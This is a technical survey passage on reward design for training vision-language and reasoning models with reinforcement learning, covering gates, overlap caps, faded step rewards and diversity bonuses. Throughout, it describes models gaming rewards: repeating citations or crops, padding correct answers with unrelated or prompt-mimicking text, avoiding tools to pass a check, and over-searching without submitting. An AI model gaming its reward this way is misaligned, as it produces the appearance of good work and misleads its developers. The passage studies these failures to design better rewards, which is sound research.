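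The screen-grounding model's repeated crops can be useful. In examples published by Yao and colleagues, the model moves a crop that missed the target, redraws one that cut the target off, and zooms in on part of an earlier crop. A crop moved to a different place passes any overlap test, but a widened crop may fail. If the new crop contains the old one and is a fifth larger in area, their IoU is 0.83, which is within a limit of 0.9 but above LAT's limit of 0.5.

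The high limit is therefore reasonable for that system, even though it is easy to evade. All earlier crops stay in the model's input, and the tool returns the same picture for the same request, so an exact repeat gives the model nothing new. If the model could choose the magnification, a second crop of the same region could be useful. In one test, Yao and colleagues rebuilt the record of the model's crops with the same coordinates but with the pictures at their original size instead of up to four times larger, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro fell from 81.15% to 68.8%. IoU depends only on the coordinates, so it can't distinguish a pointless repeat from a second look that makes small text legible.

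Zooming in usually incurs little or no penalty under these rules. In one of GazeVLM's training examples, the model reads the labels along the bottom of a chart, then looks at a larger box that contains both the labels and all the bars. The labels take up about a sixteenth of the larger box. Including a third look, at the vertical axis, the total deduction is about 0.005.

Corrections are a harder case for rules based on precision. To teach TreeVGR to notice its own mistakes, Wang and colleagues inserted a random wrong box into 4,700 of its training examples, followed by a remark that the box seems wrong. In the later reinforcement learning, however, a wrong box followed by the right one gets a box reward of 0.75, compared with 1 for the right box alone. Once the model has made the mistake, correcting it still raises the reward, but adding another copy of the right box would raise it further,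 to 0.83, even though the copy is useless. A reward could avoid this by ignoring boxes that the model has explicitly withdrawn, although the model might then list guesses and withdraw the bad ones.

The most difficult case for a cap like LAT's is when the model returns to the same place for another fact. Two steps of an argument may both depend on one table, and an accurate record would cite it twice. The model can sometimes cite a different row each time, which helps the reader more. But if a single sentence supports both steps, the model must lose half a point, omit a citation, or cite something less relevant.

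Much of the conflict disappears if a repeat leaves the reward unchanged. The model then isn't penalized for an honest second citation and gains nothing by making a copy for the reward. In a system like TimeThink, the reward for a step could be the amount by which it improves the best IoU so far with a reference segment. A first interval with an IoU of 0.5 would earn 0.5, a better one with 0.8 would earn another 0.3, and an exact copy would earn 0. This applies the principle of diminishing returns to evidence. The model also has no reason to make its first attempt worse on purpose, because it earns 0.8 in total whether it reaches an IoU of 0.8 in one step or two.

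Such a reward would still permit listing, since it doesn't penalize intervals that improve nothing. A small penalty per step, like the 0.05 per crop in the screen study, would discourage long lists but would also penalize legitimate repeats. The penalty is easier to justify for crops, which take time and computing power, than for written citations, which take almost none of either and may help a reader.

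## Paying for steps only when the task succeeds

Overlap caps and matching rules score the steps regardless of the answer they lead to. A gate makes the step reward depend on the answer as well, so a model with a wrong answer gets little or no reward for its steps. LAT's reward has a gate, and LAT's answers to multi-page questions became much less accurate without it. But a gate has no direct effect on a correct answer that cites the same region three times.

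### Four kinds of gate

The simplest gate is a threshold, such as LAT's minimum accuracy score of 0.4. If the check on the answer gives only 0 or 1, multiplying by it has the same effect. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-R2*, do this for a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia:

R = R(answer) · (1 + R(step))

R(answer) is 1 if the answer matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. R(step) is the share of retrieved passages that an outside judge considers useful. The total reward is 0 for a wrong answer and between 1 and 2 for a correct one. He et al. chose this form so that the model couldn't gain reward by retrieving good passages without solving the task.

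Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, multiply only part of the reward by correctness. Their model solves problems about diagrams and charts in numbered steps, and each step ends in a result that a program can read:

R = 0.10 · R(format) + 0.25 · R(answer) + 0.75 · R(answer) · R(step) · (1 + 0.15 · R(consistency))

R(step) is the share of the model's steps whose results match a stored reference solution, and each reference step can match only once. R(consistency) is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the final answer. A wrong answer can still receive a reward of 0.10 for its format.

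Multiplication and a threshold give different results if the answer can earn partial credit. If LAT multiplied the step reward by the accuracy score, an answer with a score of 0.3 would keep 30% of its step reward, but it gets none under the threshold.

A soft gate leaves a small step reward for wrong answers. The one in *Evidence-RL* (2026) depends on whether the model's answer relies on a particular object in the image. The training program replaces the object's part of the encoded image with an average of its surroundings and measures how much less probable the answer becomes. It then does the same to other regions of similar size. The evidence margin m runs from −1 to 1, and it is high if hiding the object hurts the answer more than hiding the other regions does. The reward is

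R = R(answer) · g(m) + 0.10 · m

g(m) = ½ · (1 + tanh(m ÷ 0.20))

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so g rises from 0 to 1. In an example from the paper, two rollouts correctly count four wheels on a car. One relies on the assumption that cars have two wheels on each side and earns 0.11. The other identifies one front wheel, two rear wheels and a spare, and earns 0.78.

A wrong answer receives between −0.10 and 0.10. This remainder can exceed the total reward for a correct answer, because g can shrink the reward for correctness almost to nothing. If R(answer) is 1 and m is −0.5, the total is −0.04, while a wrong answer with a margin of 0.9 receives +0.09. *Evidence-RL* describes the remainder as a tiebreaker that leaves correctness as the main influence on training, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

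A reverse gate makes full credit for the answer depend on the evidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Select Less, Reason More*, use one for a model that answers questions about long videos. The model starts with up to 32 frames and can twice select the ones around which it wants to see more. Its reward for the answer is

R(answer) = 1 if the answer is right and IoU ≥ 0.5

R(answer) = 0.5 if the answer is right and IoU < 0.5

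R(answer) = −1 if the answer is wrong

IoU here is the number of frames shared by the model's selection and a reference set, divided by the number of frames in either set. If both sets contain four frames, they have to share at least three, because sharing three gives an IoU of 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6, while sharing two gives only 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Selecting a frame twice doesn't raise the IoU, since a set contains each frame once.

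The reverse gate needs reference evidence for every training question. GPT-4o proposed up to eight frames for each question, and people removed the irrelevant ones. LAT had no such references for its intermediate steps, so it could have used a reverse gate only on the final box.

### A wrong answer with good steps

The weights in *StructReward* show why a plain sum is risky. Suppose a problem's reference solution and four rollouts each have five steps. The first two rollouts are correct, but the second uses an unusual method, so only its last result matches the reference. The third follows the reference but makes a mistake at the end, and the fourth is wrong throughout. All four have a valid format and a last step that agrees with their own final answer.

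| Rollout | Total without the gate | Advantage | Total with the gate | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps match | 1.21 | +1.38 | 1.21 | +1.60 |
| Correct, one step matches | 0.52 | −0.33 | 0.52 | +0.09 |
| Wrong, four steps match | 0.79 | +0.33 | 0.10 | −0.84 |
| Wrong, no step matches | 0.10 | −1.38 | 0.10 | −0.84 |

Without the gate, training makes the unusual correct solution less likely and the nearly correct one more likely. The gate reverses this, although the unusual solution becomes only very slightly more likely.

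Raising the answer weight above 0.86, the most the step term can add, would also rank every correct answer above every wrong one with the same format. But better steps would still raise the reward for wrong answers, and in a group without a correct answer, the step term would determine the whole update.

All the reinforcement learning runs in *StructReward* keep the gate, so the paper doesn't test what happens without it. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares training with and without a gate, using a model that reads two long answers to a question and picks the better one. Before choosing, the model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature. A correct choice earns 1 point, plus up to 0.5 for using the right search tool.

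When Hu and colleagues rewarded only the choice, the model stopped using the tools, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. When they gave the tool reward regardless of the choice, the model searched far too much in training and in later tests. The gate prevented both problems. Doubling the weight of the tool reward made no statistically significant difference (the two settings averaged 89.6% and 86.9% on three tests), so the gate seems to matter more than the exact weight.

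The evidence for these two failures is training curves and a description of the model's behaviour. The gate may not be the only thing that changed. Hu and colleagues give the range of the ungated reward as −0.5 to 1.5, which suggests that this version subtracted points for choosing a bad tool. It is also unclear why the model kept searching, since the tool reward has a maximum and one suitable search should have been enough to earn it.

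### How much linked rewards improve accuracy

The video model was less accurate without its reverse gate. When Li, Li and colleagues replaced the three-level reward with an ordinary right-or-wrong one, accuracy on LongVideoBench, a test with videos of up to an hour, fell from 59.8% to 57.8%. The other results fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

In both versions, the model also earned separate rewards for selecting any frames and for the IoU of its selection, regardless of its answer. The ablation therefore measures what the link to the answer adds to a reward that already rewards good evidence. Removing the separate IoU reward instead had a slightly larger effect, lowering accuracy on LongVideoBench to 56.8%. If a wrong answer earned 0 in the simplified reward, as in the paper's basic definition, the simplification also removed the penalty of −1. That alone could have lowered accuracy, so the size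 of the link's effect is uncertain.

The gated step reward in *Search-R2* made less difference. Adding it raised average accuracy on seven question sets from 38.9% to 39.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model, from 43.4% to 44.0% for one with 8 billion, and from 49.3% to 49.5% for one with 32 billion.

*Evidence-RL* reports a much larger gain. With the same data and number of training steps, a 9-billion-parameter model averaged 73.8% on nine benchmarks with the evidence margin and 61.2% with a reward for correct answers alone. But the model trained on answers alone did slightly worse than the untrained model, which averaged 62.5%. Its score on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, fell from 66.2% before training to 36.0% after. Something probably went wrong in that run. Without MMMU, the difference between the two trained models falls from 12.6 points to 9.2, which is still large.

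Neither *Search-R2* nor *Evidence-RL* compares its reward with an ungated sum of the same terms. Their results are evidence that a step reward can help when it is gated on the answer, but they give little indication of how much the gating itself contributes.

### Repetition among correct answers

Once the answer is right, the model can earn the step reward in any way the step rule allows. Suppose a question for the *Search-R2* model needs two facts. The model's first search returns three useful passages, and its second returns one useful passage and two irrelevant ones. Four of the six passages are useful, so a correct answer earns 1.67. Another rollout runs the first search twice and answers correctly because the model already knew the second fact. If the judge rates each passage on its own, all six count as useful and the reward is 2.

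If all four rollouts in a group are correct, and three search for both facts while one repeats its search, the repeating rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and the others have −0.58. The gate doesn't change these numbers. If instead one rollout repeats its search, one searches for both facts, and two give wrong answers, the repeating rollout has an advantage of +1.17 and the one that searched for both facts has +0.81. Training then reinforces both, because most of the spread in rewards comes from the wrong answers.

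The gate therefore offers less protection as the model improves. With eight rollouts per question, a model that is right 95% of the time gets all eight right in 66% of groups. In those groups, the rollouts' rewards can differ only because of format and steps. LAT's overlap cap works best in these groups, so it complements the gate, which protects the answer while the model still makes many mistakes.

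The critique-writing model learned to repeat itself despite a gate, but *StructReward* has a further rule against repetition. Each reference step can match only once, and the program divides the number of matches by the number of steps the model wrote. If five steps all match and the model adds a copy, R(step) falls from 1 to 5/6. But the formula doesn't count reference steps that the model left out. A solution whose only step contains the right final result has an R(step) of 1 and gets the full 1.21, the same as a solution with all five steps. The imitation examples, which have between 3 and 12 steps, presumably keep the model from dropping most of its steps at first, but the reward doesn't penalize it for dropping them.

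In *Evidence-RL*, the model has no citations to repeat, because the training program takes the object's box from existing image labels. But one variant had a similar problem. It calculated the margin as an average over the model's whole reasoning instead of its final answer, and the model raised this average by cutting words that had little to do with the image, until its reasoning on counting questions averaged 3.6 tokens. The reward during training was higher than with the standard version, but the average gain over the untrained model was slightly smaller (10.6 points against 11.3).

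### A reward that taught a model to avoid its tools

Correct answers can also earn a high reward by skipping the steps. ScienceOne AI (2026), in *S1-VL*, describes a case from the training of a 32-billion-parameter model that can write short programs to crop, enlarge or mark an image. The original reward was

R = 0.5 · R(answer) + 0.3 · R(consistency) + 0.2 · R(tool)

R(consistency) averaged two judgements, one of whether the reasoning supported the answer and one of whether the last crop showed enough to answer the question. R(tool) was meant to discourage redundant tool use. It was 1 if the model used the tool at most once, and fell with each further use.

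The model stopped using the tool. R(tool) didn't penalize this, and skipping the tool avoided the check on the crop, which made R(consistency) easier to earn. A gate on task success wouldn't have helped, because a correct answer without a crop could earn the full reward.

ScienceOne AI changed R(tool) to 0 when the model doesn't use the tool, halved the weight of R(tool), and added a bonus of 0.1 for using the tool at least once. The table gives the totals for a correct answer with sound reasoning, assuming that when there is no crop, R(consistency) depends only on the reasoning.

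| Tool use | Original reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| One crop that shows the evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One crop that doesn't | 0.85 | 0.85 |

After the revision, the model no longer avoided the tool, but a useless crop now earns more than no crop, even for a question that needs none. This seems at odds with the imitation data, which ScienceOne AI prepared carefully to teach the model when not to crop. *S1-VL* criticises the cropping model DeepEyes for a reward that encourages tool use in every situation, and the revised reward has a milder form of the same fault. Kim and colleagues' crop bonus also led their model to crop every time, although only correct answers earned it.

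Repeating a crop gains nothing under the revised reward, since the bonus is the same for one crop as for several and the judge evaluates only the last one. The penalty for a second crop is just 0.005 points and reaches 0.1 only at the limit of eight crops. ScienceOne AI dealt with repetition mainly before reinforcement learning, by removing imitation examples that repeatedly cropped the same or very similar regions. This was one of six filters. After imitation training, accuracy on HRBench-4K, a test with very large images, was 85.0% with all six filters and 80.3% with none, but the paper doesn't isolate the effect of removing the repetitive examples.

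Whether the revised reward has a gate is unclear. According to the text, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0, but the published formula is a plain sum. Under that formula, a wrong answer with consistent reasoning and one adequate crop earns 0.5, the same as a correct answer with no crop and reasoning that doesn't support it. Anyone who reuses the formula should add the condition that a wrong answer earns 0.

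### When every answer is wrong

A gate removes the step reward from failed attempts, but a main reason to reward steps is that successes are rare. In *StructReward*, a rollout with four good steps and a mistake earns the same 0.10 as one that is nonsense from the start, provided both have a valid format. If all eight rollouts for a question fail but have a valid format, their rewards are identical and the training program skips the group.

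Even when one of the eight rollouts succeeds, the model learns little about the individual steps. The successful rollout gets a high advantage, but the seven failures all get the same low one, however close some of them came to succeeding.

One response is to avoid questions that the model never answers correctly. ScienceOne AI sampled sixteen answers to each candidate question for training with images and removed those on which all sixteen were wrong, on the grounds that the data were probably faulty. This keeps the reward informative but also removes any sound question that the model can't yet solve.

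He and colleagues instead repair failed attempts. The same model, with a different prompt, judges whether a rollout is coherent. If it isn't, the model identifies the step where the search first went wrong, keeps everything before it and rewrites the rest. The model repairs about 30% of rollouts. Adding the repairs raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average from 35.0% to 38.9%, while the gated step reward added only 0.7 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the complete method also did better than doubling the number of rollouts. Repairs make successes more common, so more groups contain a correct answer whose steps can be rewarded.

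A soft gate keeps some guidance in failed groups, but its small rewards can still produce large advantages. Suppose four wrong answers have evidence margins of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The soft gate in *Evidence-RL* gives them rewards of 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. A prediction reward of this size caused the collapse in the household text game in the same way. *Evidence-RL* reports no such collapse. Its margin may be harder to exploit, because the model has to make its answer depend on a region it doesn't choose.

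*Lean4AgenticRL* gave its software agents stage rewards even when every rollout failed, and penalized repeated commands to limit reward hacking. A designer who wants agents to learn from step rewards on the hardest problems probably has to accept some risk of such hacking and make the step rule harder to game.

### Fading out the step reward

Another option is to reward steps early in training, when successes are rare, and stop before the model learns to exploit the reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on a 9-billion-parameter model that edits film trailers. The researchers made 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and kept 81 tasks from six of the films for testing. The tasks were to choose shots, order them, trim them to length, and make a final edit with sound and transitions.

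A language model judged every turn of the agent's work. The training program compared that score with the scores for the same turn in other rollouts and added the result to the usual advantage for the finished work:

advantage of a turn = outcome advantage + λ · step advantage

There was no gate, so a good turn earned credit even if the finished work was poor. In one run, λ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another, it stayed at 0.5 until update 20, fell to zero by update 30 and remained there. The table gives the average scores on a 0-to-1 scale, the number of tool calls per task, and the share of attempts that hit a limit before finishing.

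| Training | All tasks | Final edit | Tool calls | Cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed step reward | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Faded step reward | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With the fixed step reward, the step scores kept rising after update 30 while the outcome scores fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often never submitted its work. Zhao and colleagues call the extra calls redundant but don't report how many were duplicates. Perhaps the judge scored another inspection higher than deciding to finish.

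Fading the step reward prevented most of this. Its advantage over training on outcomes alone comes almost entirely from the final edit, the longest task. On the other three tasks, fading averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559. The untrained model's attempts at the final edit mixed good and bad turns more evenly than its attempts at the other tasks, so giving every turn the same credit was probably least informative there. However, only 26 of the test tasks were final edits, and each method was trained only once.

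The timing is also hard to copy. Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the reward after looking at the failed run in which it stayed fixed. A designer with a different task would have to run the failing version first, or watch for when step and outcome scores diverge. Without a reliable outcome score, the designer would have no signal for when to stop.

Partway through training, Li, Li and colleagues reduced the bonus for selecting frames and increased the reward for selecting the right ones. Accuracy on LongVideoBench was 59.8% with this change and 58.4% with fixed weights. Because some reward for evidence remains until the end of training, this method still needs a rule that a model can't satisfy by repetition.

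Fading out the step reward completely is less suitable if the steps are valuable in themselves. The trailer-editing agent kept some of its habits after the step reward ended. After 20 further updates on outcomes alone, it still looked at 130 images per task, compared with 84 for the agent that never had a step reward. But Kim and colleagues' model almost stopped cropping when they rewarded only its answers. A document model trained to leave a trail of evidence might keep doing so for a while after the fade and then stop, because the reward would no longer encourage it.

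## Bonuses for diversity and how models game them

A designer can also discourage repetition by rewarding outputs that differ. A limit, such as LAT's overlap cap, gives a fixed reward once outputs differ enough, while a bonus keeps growing as they differ more.

Suppose four rollouts have difference scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and are otherwise equal. A threshold of 0.5 gives all four the same reward, so GRPO's update is zero. A bonus equal to the score gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training reinforces the most unusual one most strongly even though all four were already above the threshold. The same happens in the next group, and at some point the easiest way for the model to raise its score is to write something irrelevant.

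### Different steps or different rollouts

A diversity bonus can measure variation among the steps of one rollout or among whole rollouts for the same prompt. If four rollouts each cite a single region three times, but each picks a different region, the rollouts are as varied as possible while the steps within each one don't vary at all. If all four cite the same three regions, the steps vary but the rollouts don't. A bonus for diversity between rollouts therefore doesn't stop a model from citing the same region repeatedly within a rollout, and it can even reward the repetition if the other rollouts cite different regions.

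Readers benefit from variety between the steps of an answer. Variety between rollouts is useful mainly during training, because a group of identical attempts gives GRPO no learning signal, but it also helps users who sample several answers and choose one.

### Bonuses for unusual solutions

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, added a bonus of the second kind to the training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their method, DIVER, compares the eight rollouts for each mathematics problem in two ways. Textual diversity is 1 minus the average BLEU score between a rollout and each of the others. Equational diversity is the share of a rollout's formulas that appear in none of the others. With d as the diversity score, the reward is

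R = 1 + 0.1 · min(d, 0.65) if the answer is right

R = 0 if the answer is wrong

The weight of 0.1 also shrinks during training. The ceiling makes DIVER's reward a bonus up to 0.65 and a limit beyond that.

Hu and colleagues compared this gated version with three others. When they gave the bonus to all responses, or only to wrong ones, the outputs became extremely long and test accuracy fell badly. Adding a length penalty while giving the bonus to all responses kept the outputs shorter, but accuracy was still poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses worked best. They plot the four runs as curves without reporting exact numbers, but describe the differences as severe.

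A model can raise both measures by writing longer solutions. Suppose a solution has 100 words, of which 60 also occur in another rollout. Counting single words only, the overlap is 0.6 and the difference is 0.4. If the model adds 200 words that the other rollout lacks, the overlap falls to 60 ÷ 300 = 0.2 and the difference rises to 0.8. If a solution's five formulas all appear elsewhere, its equational diversity is 0, but adding 15 new formulas of any kind raises it to 0.75.

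If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, a diversity bonus that isn't gated on correctness is the only source of difference in their rewards, and GRPO magnifies even small differences. The length penalty stops the model from using length to make its answers different, but the bonus still rewards unusual wrong answers.

Hu and colleagues present their bonus as potential-based shaping, but the potential in their formula doesn't return to zero at the end of the output, so the bonus isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. The potential also depends on the other rollouts, which aren't part of the state. The method therefore needs both the gate and the ceiling.

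The table compares the finished method with three others. The first is GRPO with a looser cap on increases in probability, which DIVER also uses. The second keeps the model's choice of tokens from becoming too predictable, and the third rewards groups in which at least one attempt succeeds. Accuracy is the average over six sets of math problems.

| Training | Accuracy | At least one of eight attempts right | Textual diversity | Equational diversity |
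|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER | 43.1% | 60.8% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| GRPO with a looser cap | 40.7% | 57.4% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Less predictable tokens | 41.8% | 58.0% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Success of the group | 41.5% | 56.3% | 0.44 | 0.20 |

DIVER's gain of 2.4 points over GRPO is probably real, since four other models gained between 1.5 and 1.7 points. But plain GRPO produced the most varied solutions and the lowest accuracy, so DIVER can't have worked simply by making solutions more varied. DIVER's average textual diversity is also above the ceiling of 0.65, so a typical solution already received the full bonus on this measure, and more variation would not have increased it.

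In an earlier experiment without a diversity bonus, Hu and colleagues sampled sixteen responses per problem and trained one model on the eight most varied and another on the eight least varied. The first scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects. This is good evidence that varied responses help a model learn, and it suggests that selecting them may be an alternative to rewarding them.

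### A correct answer followed by something else

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, encountered an exploit that involves no wrong answers. They wanted a model to give several good responses that differ in meaning. Their program turns each response into a vector of length 1 and builds a table L of the similarity between every pair. The determinant of L, a single number calculated from its entries, is the squared volume that the vectors span. For two responses with cosine similarity c, it is 1 − c², which is 1 if they are unrelated and 0 if they are identical.

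Each response earns its quality score plus the amount it adds to the group's diversity:

R = R(quality) + α · log [det(L + I) ÷ det(L without this response + I)]

α is a weight, and I adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the table so that the logarithm stays finite. With two responses and α = 1, an unrelated response earns 0.69 and an exact copy earns 0.41.

They chose the determinant because a model can get a high average distance from just two clusters of answers that lie far apart. They demonstrated this by training models to recommend a city and sampling each model 100 times. The model trained without a diversity term named Tokyo 97 times. The model rewarded for average distance named four cities, and 85 of its answers were New Orleans or Asheville. The model rewarded for the determinant named eleven cities, although 45 of its answers were Budapest.

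A better measure of diversity didn't prevent gaming. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, Chen and colleagues first used a quality score that checked only the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. In one example, it correctly works out that Gretchen has 110 coins, then starts on a multiple-choice question about the last digits of powers of five. The extra text makes the response different from the others in its group without changing the answer.

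They then multiplied the diversity term by the similarity between the prompt and the response, so that off-topic text would earn less. The model adapted by adding text that resembled the prompt. When asked how many hours Bobby spends on lunches and breaks in five days, it answers 5, then makes up and solves a second problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog. The second problem uses the same name and style but has nothing to do with the question.

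Chen and colleagues show one output for each exploit and don't report how often either occurred. The outputs still show that the reward allowed such exploits and that a similarity test wasn't enough to block them.

### Why a gate on the answer isn't enough

The bonus in this study had no gate, but a gate like DIVER's wouldn't have helped, because it checks whether the answer is correct, and both of these answers are. If one of four correct solutions continues with an unrelated problem, all four still get a bonus, and the padded solution gets the largest. The model can vary any text that the answer check ignores without risking the rest of its reward.

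DIVER had the same opening, since its reward checked only the final answer while its diversity measures covered the whole response. Several differences may explain why it succeeded anyway:

- The ceiling left little to gain from padding, because ordinary solutions were already near it or above it.
- The bonus was never more than 0.065 and shrank as training went on.
- DIVER's solutions were typically 1,600 to 1,800 tokens long, so an added paragraph changes the comparison only slightly. The settings for GSM8K allowed 256 tokens, and a short solution can leave more than half of that for unrelated text.

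No experiment distinguishes between these explanations. A larger weight hardly changed DIVER's accuracy as long as the gate stayed in place, which counts somewhat against the second explanation. There is also some evidence that the rest of the output stayed sound. When another language model ranked the solutions for completeness, logic, relevance and efficiency, DIVER's came first or joint first in 76.4% of cases, compared with 31.7% for the next best method.

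The two results are therefore compatible. In the ungated versions of DIVER, the model could earn the bonus without solving the problem, and the gate stopped this. The model trained on GSM8K solved the problem first and then earned the bonus, which no check on the answer can prevent.

Chen and colleagues solved their problem with a reward model that reads the entire response. They report that the added text disappeared. With the diversity term, the model answered 76.3% of GSM8K questions correctly on the first attempt, compared with 76.8% without it. It got at least one of ten attempts right on 91.2% of questions, compared with 87.9%. However, the reward no longer follows fixed rules, and a trained reward model has weaknesses of its own. Accuracy also still depended on the strength of the bonus. In a run with α = 2, they shrank I to a tenth of its size, which makes the penalty for similar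 responses much harsher, and first-attempt accuracy fell from 76.7% to 63.5%.

A simpler rule would stop the output at the final answer. That would have blocked both examples, though a model could put the irrelevant text before the answer instead.

### Cases where a diversity term seems to have helped

He, Lyu and Fung (2026), in *Dancing in Chains*, trained RebuttalAgent, a model that drafts authors' replies to peer reviewers of scientific papers. Diversity makes up 30% of its reward. A copy of the model from before reinforcement learning scores how much each reply differs from a fixed set of bad, formulaic replies, rather than from other steps or rollouts. Identical rollouts could therefore all score well, and so could replies that follow a new formula not in the set.

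He and colleagues write that without this term, the replies became repetitive and followed a template. Their evidence is one pair of replies to a reviewer who asks whether an algorithm has to start again when new "evidence variables" come in. The model trained without the term gives a numbered list of four changes to the paper, all of which make the same point. The full model writes a more natural paragraph. But the algorithm must start again according to the first reply and needn't according to the second, so at least one reply is wrong, and the comparison doesn't establish which. The published ablations remove other parts of the reward but not this one. The pair shows that the style changed in one case, which is weak evidence that the term improved the replies.

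Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RS-HyRe-R1*, have better evidence. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to find objects and answer questions in satellite and aerial images. They were concerned that such models settle for the most obvious feature and ignore the rest of the scene. Their reward is

R = 0.1 · R(format) + 0.7 · R(accuracy) + 0.2 · R(diversity)

R(diversity) is 1 minus the average similarity between a rollout's reasoning and the reasoning of the other qualifying rollouts. A rollout qualifies if it has a valid format and an accuracy score above 0.80.

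In the ablation, the model without the diversity term learned faster at first, then levelled off, and the full model overtook it on all three tasks. Zhou and colleagues show this comparison only as curves. Even with the gate, a model can gain reward by giving up some accuracy for diversity. When the task is to locate an object, the accuracy score is the IoU of the model's box. A box with an IoU of 0.81 and a diversity of 0.3 earns 0.727 in total, slightly more than the 0.723 for a box with an IoU of 0.89 and no diversity.

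The full model's responses grew to between 350 and 400 tokens, compared with 150 to 180 for a model rewarded only for correctness. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of deeper reasoning. They may be right, since accuracy also rose, but a model can also write longer responses by padding them to earn a diversity bonus. The reward doesn't check whether the reasoning describes the image correctly, so someone would have to compare the reasoning with the images to find out.

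The novelty rule in *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) is a limit. A laboratory at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou trained these models to play characters in games. After imitation training, they sometimes copied their own earlier lines, wrote too much or broke the formatting rules. The reward for the next stage is

R = min(R(format), R(length), R(novelty))

Each term is 1 or 0, so a reply earns 1 only if it passes all three tests. If the terms were added instead, a reply that repeated an old line would still earn two thirds of the maximum for having the right format and length.

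The novelty test compares every sentence in the reply with every sentence the character has already spoken. For each comparison, it divides the number of adjacent letter pairs the two sentences share by the number that occur in either, and the reply fails if any result exceeds 0.4. "Good night" and "Good night to all" share 8 of 13 pairs, or 0.62, so the second would fail after the first. "Good morning" shares only 4 of 14 pairs with "Good night", or 0.29, and would pass. Once every reply in a group passes, there is no further reward for being unusual.

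The rule ignores sentences of fewer than five characters, doesn't compare sentences within one reply, and can miss paraphrases. None of the three tests measures whether the reply makes sense, so during this stage the model's ability to write coherent replies has to come from its earlier training. The finished models also went through a further training stage, so their quality is weak evidence for the novelty test in particular.

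### Checking the same text that earns the bonus

A limit is safer than a bonus for controlling repetition within one output. It removes the gain from copying and then has no further effect on the model, whereas a bonus keeps rewarding unnecessary differences. No experiment here compares the two on the same task, so this conclusion is based on the arithmetic and on how the bonuses failed.

A bonus makes more sense for encouraging varied attempts across rollouts. The quality check should then cover all the text used to measure diversity. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes such a reward, in which a reward model scores the response, the diversity bonus applies only if the score is above a threshold that depends on the prompt, and separate penalties cover excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. For image generation, *GARDO* (2025) multiplies an image's advantage by its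 distance from the most similar image in the group, but only if the advantage is positive. A poor image therefore gains nothing from being unusual, and an exact copy of a good image gets an advantage of zero. Using the nearest image also prevents two distant clusters of near-copies from counting as diverse.

For a document-reading model, a diversity bonus might grow with the distance between the boxes the model cites. A model with the right answer could then earn the bonus by citing the four corners of the page. Counting only boxes that individually pass a relevance test would remove most of that gain, to the extent that the test is reliable. The number of boxes that count would also need a limit, or the model could cite every region that passes.
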